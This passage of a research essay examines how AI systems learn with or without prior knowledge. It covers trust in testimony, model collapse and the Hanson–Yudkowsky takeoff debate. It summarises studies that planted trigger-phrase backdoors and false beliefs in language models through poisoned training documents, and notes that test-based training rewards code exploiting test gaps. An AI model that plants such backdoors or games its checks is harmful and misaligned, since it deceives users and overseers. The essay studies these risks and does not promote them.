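| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
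| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Historical models trained on later text score higher, but they also have more weights, and the amount of training data varies. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, for example, GPT-1900 learned from 22 billion tokens, less than a tenth of talkie's total. Old text also has to be scanned from paper, which introduces many errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary scans achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

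For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing. It did better than talkie overall, but the gap shrank by about half once they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models performed similarly in basic language understanding and arithmetic. This is what one would expect if text from any period teaches much the same general skills, while the specific facts it teaches depend on what people had discovered and written down by then.

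Modern knowledge also leaks into these models, which could make them look more inventive than they are. Luo and colleagues mention a model of nineteenth-century London that writes "Digitized by Google". Despite its 1930 cutoff, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used Claude, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers during its later training, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behavior. Luo and colleagues were stricter, training their model to follow instructions using answers made only of words from a historical passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". If a historical model one day produces general relativity, its makers will have to show that the theory was not in its training data.

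A smaller experiment, *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), trained a model with 110 million weights on astronomy texts that put the Earth at the center of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements suggesting that the Earth moves, but it had produced them more often before this training, when it had learned only from general writing. The statements also did not form a coherent argument. They look like chance combinations of words from a very small model, and the study does not claim that the model reasoned its way toward a Sun-centered system.

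A model may be able to guess some of the facts missing from its training data without being able to tell which guesses are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) studies this with the "monofact rate", the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from a method that I. J. Good developed from a suggestion by Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds and 8 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 8%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others are probably missing from it. In tests on materials science and gene regulation, models whose data had a higher monofact rate made more discoveries. The paper also relates the number of discoveries to the number of false statements, since a model has to go beyond its data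 to produce either.

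## How unreliable information can mislead a learner

An engineer who reads that a processor runs best at 300 degrees will suspect a misprint, but a learner with no built-in knowledge has nothing to compare the figure with. Its own experiments and calculations can mislead it too, because it takes some knowledge to notice that a result looks wrong.

### Whether to trust what others say

The philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that we believe witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. He concluded that we should trust a report less if the witnesses are few, contradict each other, stand to gain, or speak too hesitantly or too forcefully, or if it describes something unlike anything we have seen. His example was an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts he heard of frost. Hume thought the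 prince reasoned correctly, even though the accounts were true. Water freezes suddenly instead of thickening as it cools, so nothing the prince had seen in a warm country could have led him to expect it.

On this view, a blank learner would have to compare many reports with the facts before it could believe any. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists several objections. A learner who checks Alice's word by asking Bill then has to check Bill's. Nobody has time to confirm enough history, medicine and biology in person. Three-year-olds seem to learn from their parents, although they have checked hardly any of what their parents say. O'Brien (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, disputes that Hume himself held such a strict view.

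Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, replied in 1764 that people are born with a "principle of credulity", a tendency to believe what others tell them. *T. Reid's argument*, a set of course notes, quotes his evidence: if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in children, who learn to resist it as they grow up.

Following Reid's answer, a machine's designer would build trust into the starting program, with a rule such as "treat a statement as true unless something counts against it". But Reid also thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth, and the designer can't make everyone who writes on the internet truthful. The encyclopedia entry describes an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English. It appears to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends.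 The reader has no particular reason to doubt this and no good reason to believe it, and a learner that starts with no knowledge is in the same position with every book in a library.

A learner that predicts text can at first avoid deciding which statements to rely on, because it only has to learn what people write. It can predict that some documents will call the Earth flat without treating the Earth as flat. It has to make that decision once it starts using the statements to design something.

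### The arithmetic of agreement

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change the learner's mind:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

Suppose a source answers yes/no questions correctly 60% of the time. If it confirms a claim, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, one confirmation makes the claim 60% likely. Ten independent confirmations multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which makes the claim about 98% likely.

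If nine of the ten sources copied the first, they would have agreed with it whether the claim was true or false, so their reports multiply the odds by 1 and the claim's probability stays at 60%. A learner that treats ten web pages as ten independent sources can be far too confident. It can sometimes detect copying from shared mistakes, since two documents that misspell the same name in the same odd way probably have a common source.

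The learner may also not know how accurate its sources are. Suppose it thinks the whole group is equally likely to be 60% accurate or 40% accurate. If ten sources then make the same claim, it is equally likely that they are 60% accurate and the claim is true, or that they are 40% accurate and the claim is false, so the probability that the claim is true stays at exactly 50%. More reading doesn't help, because two independent sources agree 52% of the time at either level of accuracy.

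One check can greatly reduce this uncertainty. Suppose the ten sources, now known to be independent, also agree on a second claim, and the learner confirms that claim by experiment. This result is 58 times as likely from an accurate group as from an inaccurate one. The learner can now be about 98% sure that the group is accurate, and the probability that the original claim is true rises from 50% to about 97%. A second successful check raises it to 98%, about as high as it would be if the learner knew the group was accurate.

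Checking the record of a single source takes longer. In 20 checks, a source that is 60% accurate will typically be right 12 times and wrong 8. That record favors 60% accuracy over 40% by only about five to one. After 100 checks with the same share of right answers, the odds are more than 3,000 to one.

Agreement between sources is less informative for yes/no questions because everyone who gets the answer wrong gives the same wrong answer. If a question has 100 possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly among the 99 wrong ones, two independent sources that agree are about 98% likely to be right, even if each is only 40% accurate. Agreement between careless sources is therefore good evidence about a date or a long number. It is much weaker evidence if many people share a misconception or someone has deliberately spread a falsehood.

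The starting odds also matter. If Hume's prince gave frost one chance in a thousand, reports of it from ten independent witnesses, each 60% accurate, would raise the probability to only about 5%. A blank learner would more often make the opposite mistake and believe false reports. It has never seen water of any kind, so frost would seem no stranger to it than rain, and many things that people have made up would seem no stranger either.

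### Planted documents

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to mislead a model that trains on web pages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text. If that were true, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

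The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In a second experiment, the researchers trained an existing model further, teaching it to switch from English to German after a certain phrase. They varied the share of planted text from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended on the number of planted documents. Further training on clean text weakened the effect only slowly.

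A learner therefore can't rely on a large amount of good text to protect it from a few bad documents. But this attack is easier than planting a false belief, because ordinary documents rarely contain the chosen phrase, so little in the clean text contradicts the planted lesson. A false date for a famous battle, by contrast, would have to compete with every document that gives the right one.

### Planted facts

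Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply a model can absorb a false statement. They chose 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors in physics. For each one, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on the mixture. Then they tested whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally as it does true statements.

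One planted fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested models trained on such facts by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's repair costs, and their answers generally fit the planted fact. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false made little difference. When a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the trained models usually kept their position and often argued back with details from the planted documents.

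Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In tests on a second model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers prompted it to think critically for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. If the model reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely changed that conclusion, whether it was true or false.

Models abandoned false facts much more easily when those facts appeared only in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen belief in such facts by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenge the model still abandoned the false facts more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

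The model's existing knowledge was its main protection. After training on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text. Across the 24 facts, the probability the original model assigned to a false statement explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of how well the planting worked.

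The source's reputation made almost no difference. The researchers rewrote the documents to mention well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and the model learned the false fact about equally well each time. It mattered more whether the documents stated the fact clearly and agreed with each other. In this experiment, the model was closer to Reid's trusting child than to Hume's careful judge of witnesses. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier work in which models did learn to favor sources that looked reliable, so their result may depend on the setting.

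All of these models had knowledge from ordinary pretraining that could help them resist false claims. A blank learner would have no such knowledge, so an obviously false law of gravity might be as easy to plant in it as a wrong baking temperature. Planting either would still take many documents, since the false facts in the Llama experiments usually took hold after between 2,000 and 10,000.

### Training on a model's own output

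False information can also build up without anyone intending to mislead. Language models now write much of the text on the web, and later models train on it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval churches produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the general finding that rare events disappear first and the model's output becomes narrower.

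Chance alone can make a fact disappear when models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose three documents in a million mention a certain fact, and each new model trains on a million documents from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. After one generation, there is about a 5% chance that no document mentions the fact. After ten generations, the chance is about 60%. Once the fact has disappeared, no later model can recover it from the text.

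Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all of it. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories. Errors increased with every round when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The larger collection doesn't fully explain this result, because models trained on equally large sets of purely machine-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

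They also explained the difference with a simple mathematical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *c* be the average squared error of the first fit. If new data replace old data, the error after *n* rounds is *n* × *c*. If the data accumulate, the new data in round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total. Their random errors shift the fit by about 1/*i* as much, and so add about *c*/*i*² to the squared error. The total is then at most

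*c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds 1.65 × *c*. After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large as at the start if the data are replaced, but at most about 1.55 times as large if they accumulate.

This remedy is only partial. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces, keeping the originals slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data still ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a model can stop improving as its training set grows even if only one part in a thousand of the data is synthetic. This is compatible with the earlier mathematical result that errors needn't grow forever as generations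 pass, because the proof concerns whether extra data keeps helping.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy from earlier work, regularly adding new real data. This requires telling real text from machine-written text. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the studies that established model collapse give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabeled collection is contaminated. It also notes that language models can lose facts while remaining fluent, so fluent writing is weak evidence that a model has kept its facts.

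AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games without collapsing because the rules of Go determined who won each game, and those results corrected its mistakes. A system that trains on its own writing about chemistry gets no such correction unless somebody tests its claims.

### Experiments that give the wrong answer

A learner that distrusts other people's reports can run its own experiments, but these can also mislead it, even if nobody interferes. Suppose an AI compares the speed of an old program and a new one, and always runs the old one first. The first run loads the data from disk into fast memory, so the second run can read it more quickly. The new program will look faster even if it is slightly slower. The order of the runs is a confounder, something that changes along with the cause the learner wants to study and affects the result. Repeating the comparison many times in the same order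 only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Choosing the order at random would remove the bias, but the learner has to think of doing so.

Faulty instruments cause a similar problem. If a thermometer has random errors of about one degree, the average of 100 readings will be off by about a tenth of a degree. But if the thermometer also reads two degrees too high every time, taking more readings with it will not reveal that error.

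In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They had recorded thousands of neutrinos, and random error could not explain the result. The result contradicted relativity, so other physicists doubted it at once and the team kept searching for a fault. They eventually found a badly connected optical cable and a clock problem. A learner with the same equipment but no built-in knowledge would have had no reason to find the speed surprising, and it might have built a theory of physics in which neutrinos travel faster than light.

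Simulations can mislead a learner even more, because it can unknowingly select designs that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. Suppose an AI tries 1,000 chip designs that are all equally fast, and the simulator's estimate of each one is typically off by 1%. The top-scoring design will appear about 3% faster than average, only because its speed was overestimated the most. The more designs the AI tries, the larger this error tends to be. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in simulated physics, warned in 1994 that evolution would exploit any bug that let a creature gain free energy.

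A learner can also waste time on experiments that teach it nothing. One popular way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent when it fails to predict what it will see, because surprises often mean there is something new to learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put such an agent in a maze with a television that showed a random channel whenever the agent pressed a button. The agent could never predict the next channel, so it kept getting rewarded for changing it and became much slower at learning to reach the end of the maze. Rewarding an agent for how much it learns from an observation, as Cowsik and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

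### Mistakes in derivation

Correct reasoning from a false premise can produce a false conclusion, and checking the reasoning won't reveal the error. If an AI wrongly believes that its computer has twice as much memory as it does, it can prove that a program will fit when it won't, and the program will crash.

Contradictory premises are worse in principle, because in ordinary logic a single contradiction lets a system prove anything. Suppose a system holds both that the server is on and that the server is off. From "the server is on", it can infer "the server is on or the Moon is made of cheese". Since it also holds that the server is off, it can then conclude that the Moon is made of cheese. A system that has read two encyclopedias will certainly hold contradictory statements, so it needs a way to keep them separate or to treat both as uncertain.

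Many systems generate answers faster than people can verify them and rely on an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. Suppose one program in a thousand is correct, and the tests pass every correct program and reject 99% of the incorrect ones. About ten incorrect programs will still pass for every correct one. Training on the approved programs would teach the system to write code that passes the tests, including code that exploits their gaps.

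Some systems that lack a checker, such as Agent0, train on the answer they give most often. This works well if the model is right more than half the time. But suppose that on one problem it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. If the system takes the majority of 11 answers, it will train on the wrong answer about 75% of the time. With 101 answers, the figure is about 98%. Collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to say, because they all come from the same model and reflect its misconceptions.

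Small errors also add up over a long argument. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and depends on the one before, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being right throughout. To raise this to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time. With 99% reliable steps, a system can also reach about 90% by checking every step, catching nine errors in ten and redoing those steps.

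The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the result and that nothing later corrects it. This is less true of many real tasks. When a program crashes on its first run, the programmer can see that something is wrong and fix it before continuing. Long chains are most dangerous where mistakes stay hidden until the end, as they might in chip design.

### Checking one channel against another

A learner can catch many of these errors by comparing channels, because a mistake in one often leaves the others unaffected.

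| Channel used as a check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Contradictions, arithmetic mistakes, results that known laws rule out | False statements that are consistent with everything else the learner holds |
| Experiment | False reports and false premises about things the learner can observe | Faults in its own instruments, and claims about the past or about places it can't reach |
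| Learning from others | Faulty instruments, gaps in a proof, explanations the learner had not considered | Mistakes that everyone shares or copied from the same source |

Combining checks can be very effective if they miss false claims independently. If each of three such checks misses a tenth of all false claims, only one false claim in a thousand gets past all three. But if an AI learned how to read its thermometer from a manual with a misprint, its experiment will agree with the manual because both contain the same error, and the second check adds nothing.

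Checks also work better when they differ in kind. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed inconsistencies in his calculations with large sets of prime numbers. After months of ruling out mistakes in his programs and other causes, he traced the inconsistencies to his new Pentium processor, which occasionally made errors in division. Repeating the calculation on the same processor would have given the same wrong result, but an older processor gave the right one. An AI that checks its reasoning by running a second copy of itself is in a worse position than Nicely was, because both copies may have learned the same falsehood.

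A learner doesn't have to check every claim it reads, although a strict reading of Hume might suggest otherwise. If it picks 300 statements at random from a collection, tests them and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the statements in the collection are false. A newcomer therefore has a reason to trust a good encyclopedia after a fairly small number of experiments, at least for the kinds of statements it can test.

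Random checks are a poor defense against deliberate deception, though. Souly and colleagues trained each of their largest models on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents if the average document has a thousand tokens. A random sample of 300 would have only about a 0.03% chance of including any of the 250 planted documents. A learner that expects deception has to concentrate its checks on the claims that would do the most damage if they were false.

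### How an early mistake can last

New evidence usually corrects a mistaken belief, but a learner's beliefs also affect what evidence it collects. In the extreme case, an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior never makes the observation that would prove it wrong. Ordinary learners can also keep a mistaken belief, even without such a prior.

Suppose an AI has two ways to train its successor. One works 80% of the time and the other 60%. It tries each once and then keeps using whichever worked. There is a 12% chance that the better method fails on its first trial while the worse one succeeds. The AI would then choose the worse method, which would work often enough to seem like a good choice. Unless it tried the other method again, it wouldn't discover that the other method is better.

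The same thing can happen with sources. A learner might be 90% sure of a false claim when it meets a new source that denies it. Suppose the learner thinks the source is equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin flip. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in the claim should fall from 90% to about 79%, but its confidence that the source is accurate should also fall, from 50% to about 26%. This is reasonable given what the learner believed, because a source that contradicts something almost certainly true is probably unreliable. If the learner then stops reading the source, it misses the corrections that would have changed its mind. If it keeps reading and tests some of the source's other claims, it can find out that the source was right.

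Automatic filtering can make the problem permanent. A company might have a model check each document in a training collection against what the model has already learned, and discard any that appear to contain errors. If the model has learned something false, it will discard the accurate documents on that subject and keep the mistaken ones. The next model trained on the collection will have even less chance of learning the truth. Each round of filtering also makes the collection more consistent, so the error becomes harder to notice.

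A learner can reduce the risk by occasionally returning to methods it has rejected and sources it distrusts. This takes time, and most will turn out to be as bad as they seemed. It also helps to record where each belief came from. A historian who learns that a chronicle was forged can go through her notes and reconsider every claim that relied on it. A neural network spreads what it has learned across its weights and doesn't record which source each claim came from. If its developers discover a bad source after training, they can try to train the false claims out, or remove the source from the training data and retrain the network from the start.

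## Whether a fast takeoff requires prior knowledge

An AI that never reads has to rediscover everything people already know, though reading would also teach it some falsehoods. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this rediscovery would slow the AI down, and argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias from June to December 2008 and again before an audience in 2011.

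### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else in the world. He thought this depended mainly on architecture, meaning the general design of a mind. He attributed humans' overtaking of animals that had a head start of millions of years to the design of the human brain. He guessed that about ten deep insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind as clever as a person's.

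Hanson thought ability comes mostly from content, meaning the huge number of specific facts, skills and small inventions that people have accumulated. He counted the working habits of farms and factories as content, along with what is in books. He argued that if some people were given better brains but left in a forest, cut off from everyone else, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it had so much more to build on.

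In Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary from 2011, Hanson set out what would have to happen for a system that knows almost nothing to overtake the world:

1. Many powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered, and using each one means rebuilding the mind.
2. A research team finds one of them and builds an AI around it.
3. The AI finds more such insights faster than all the other teams put together, and rebuilds itself each time.
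4. It becomes so good at learning that within a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world combined.

Hanson rejected the first step. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He also cited Lenat, who had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson thought culture explained the large gap between humans and chimpanzees, because culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it.

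The fourth step also has a weakness. A better thinker can learn more from evidence, but it still needs evidence. A system that starts with almost no knowledge must either wait for the results of its own experiments or use results from people, which would make it dependent on human knowledge.

### How the predictions have fared

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 without human games, seemed to support Yudkowsky's view. He wrote that the program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much prior knowledge.

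Yudkowsky expected critics to answer that Go is a closed system. He wrote that they would then have to assume both that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would learn slowly, and that an AI can't quickly absorb those facts from people. The first assumption holds wherever an experiment takes months, but the second has proved false, because language models take in human writing about a million times as fast as a person reads.

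In 2023, a reviewer read about 700 pages of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky to see whose predictions had done better. Hanson had admired Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give an AI knowledge by entering millions of facts by hand, while Yudkowsky had said that it understood almost nothing about the real world. Modern systems do not use Cyc, so the reviewer judged that Yudkowsky had been right about it. Hanson did better on computing power, which mattered far more than Yudkowsky had expected. He had also predicted that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread from one to another, which has largely happened.

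The reviewer left the question of content open but leaned slightly toward Hanson, because GPT-4 and similar systems had trained on a large share of what people have written. The review also claimed that the leading programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 could not learn without human data. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program started with random weights and used no human games, although its designers shaped its rewards by hand.

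One commenter on the review said that the systems behind the current excitement relied very heavily on imitating human experts and mostly produced no new knowledge. Language models do still begin by imitating people, but the claim about new knowledge is out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which AI agents worked on an open problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

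Hanson was right that a general AI would need a great deal of content. But he expected people to enter much of it by hand before a system could read for itself, whereas language models learned to read from text alone.

### Reading everything at once

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that this store of text, which he called a content overhang, could itself set off a takeoff. He imagined a system that understands what it reads only as well as a ten-year-old but reads far faster than any person. It would master the Library of Congress within a few weeks and then know more than anyone alive. The jump would need no new insight into thinking, because the knowledge had accumulated over centuries and only the ability to read it was missing.

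This can happen suddenly only if the AI learns to read late and all at once. Language models learned to read gradually, from the same text that gave them their facts. By the time they could do research, they had already read much of the internet, so a takeoff that starts from such a model can't get the same boost again. The model could still learn from private records and from whatever it missed in the text it had, whereas an AI that started with no knowledge would still have all of this material to learn from.

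A system that has read everything faces a different limit, the pace of new discoveries, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), he imagined a student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks. Another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she already knew. From then on she could learn only as fast as physicists make discoveries. Lee suspected that AI systems would level off near human ability on many tasks for the same reason. He thought that going further would take trial and error, like Thomas Edison's tests of 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament.

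Lee's expectation has not held where trials are quick. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The model rewrote the code, timed it and tried again, which is the trial and error that Lee described, except that each trial needs only a computer.

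Lee also argued that no single AI would master everything, because knowledge of one subject, such as French literature, is little use in another, such as rocket design. But one model can know about both, so this alone doesn't stop a single system from becoming expert in many fields. His better argument is that much valuable knowledge has never been public. Rocket companies and chip makers keep it in their databases and their employees' heads, and an AI has no access to it unless the companies share it or somebody steals it.

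### Four starting points

How fast an AI could learn depends on where it starts and what it has access to.

| Starting point | What it could learn | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and sealed off | Universal structure, and mathematics if its program includes rules of inference | Its own computing power |
| Blank, with experiments | Also the contingent facts that its instruments can reveal | How long experiments take, and how many must happen in order |
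| Blank, with a library | Also much of what people have written, both true and false | A training run of about three months with present methods |
| Pretrained on human text | New facts and skills, added to what it has already read | Experiments, further training runs and human decisions |

A sealed system could become very good at finding patterns and proving theorems. It might also find a shorter or faster version of its own learning rule. But it could become better at mathematics than anyone else without learning that an outside world exists. If it can time its own code or test its own memory, it is already experimenting and is not completely sealed.

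A blank system could learn about chips by experiment, but slowly. Even with a working factory, a hundred batches, each designed in response to the last, would take 25 years. A system with only robot arms and raw materials would first have to work out how to make glass and purify metals. Software is much quicker to study, although the computer and programming language also come from people.

Every language model starts as a blank system with random weights and access to a large collection of text, and about three months of training turns it into a pretrained model. Building in prior knowledge therefore saves only one training run, provided the system has the text and a learning rule that works. The learning rule is the harder condition to meet, because researchers ran a great many experiments to find training methods that work at this scale.

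A better learning rule could greatly shorten the three months. In twenty years, a regular reader covers about a hundred-thousandth as much text as Llama 3 processed. A machine that needed only that much could process it at Llama 3's pace in less than a minute and a half. Nobody knows whether a blank machine could learn this efficiently. If one could, Yudkowsky would be right that architecture largely determines how fast a system acquires content, though the machine would still need the text.

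### Necessary, or only faster

Prior knowledge can't be necessary for every learner. The first humans had no books and no teachers who understood electricity, yet their descendants built chip factories, although they started with evolved brains and took around 300,000 years. A machine that can act on the world could in principle also learn what it needs on its own. Only a system that can't observe the world strictly needs to be given the facts that reasoning alone can't establish.

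A fast takeoff has a deadline by definition, so an AI may not have time to discover every fact it needs. Suppose it needs to know how a new kind of transistor behaves, and making and testing one takes at least three months. An AI that has to finish within a month can get the answer only from someone who already has it, whereas an AI with ten years could run the test itself, and reading the answer would only save it time. Any fact that takes longer than the takeoff to discover must therefore come from people or from earlier experiments, unless the AI can find a plan that doesn't need that fact.

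The answer also depends on when the takeoff is said to begin. On the usual definition, it begins when AI reaches roughly human level. A system that can do AI research as well as people must already know a lot about computers and training methods, and the time it spent learning them doesn't slow the takeoff. But in the scenario that Hanson was criticizing, the takeoff begins when the system knows almost nothing, so the system must both acquire that knowledge and improve itself within a few weeks. Such a forecast requires either a library and a much better learning rule than present ones, or a world in which experiments finish very quickly.

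### The part that cannot be hurried

A simple formula shows how much slow work can hold back an otherwise fast system:

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*).

Here *f* is the share of the original time spent on work that cannot be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose a project takes a year, 10% of which is spent waiting for experiments. If everything else becomes a thousand times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/1,000 = 0.1009 years, or about 37 days, which is only about ten times as fast as before.

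| Share that cannot be hurried | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 1,000 times as fast | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has encountered this law because code now needs review faster than people can read it.

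The formula applies to a fixed list of tasks, but a more intelligent system might change the list. If better-chosen experiments halved the number of rounds, the waiting in the year-long project would fall from 10% to 5% of the original time, and the speed-up would rise from about 10 to about 20. With a tenth of the rounds, the speed-up would be about 92. Running experiments side by side also reduces the waiting.

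Bostrom made a similar point when Lee interviewed him. Lee had objected that building tiny machines atom by atom would take years of trial and error. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. This is a good reply if the designer already understands the materials well enough to tell which structures would work, but a blank learner would need experiments to find that out.

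Human work can also stop being a bottleneck as AI takes over more of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of technical progress on AI research. Efficiency gains let the same computer do more AI research, which raises *s*. Capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do, which lowers *f*. In the formula above, raising *s* can never bring the speed-up past 1/*f*, so capability gains matter more once *s* is already large.

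But new bottlenecks can appear as old ones disappear. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that helps to improve only one of two algorithms that a training process needs. As that algorithm comes to need less compute, the other accounts for a growing share of the total, and progress stalls unless the AI learns to improve it too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a processor, even a very intelligent AI can at most double its speed on that processor. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

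### Computing power for experiments

AI research may seem to avoid slow physical work, since its experiments run on computers. But they need a lot of computing power, and an AI that writes better software does not thereby get more chips. Economists therefore ask how far more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the formula used by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, research effort is

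F = (γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

*K* is computing power for research, *L* is the labor of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight given to computing power. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's, with γ in place of *f*. Other values of σ give very different results. The table shows the results if labor grows a thousandfold, computing power stays the same and γ is 0.1.

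| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 9.9 times |
| 1 | About 500 times |
| 2.58 | About 840 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, adding AI researchers can't raise a laboratory's research effort past a fixed limit. An intelligence explosion would then require a 1% increase in the stock of past discoveries to raise the pace of new ones by more than 1%, with no increase in effort. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, adding AI researchers can keep raising research effort, and an explosion is possible if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

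Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and employees must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. The resulting estimate of 2.58 means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rises about sixfold.

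They then tried another model, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. Values below zero are impossible in theory, but the margin of error includes zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

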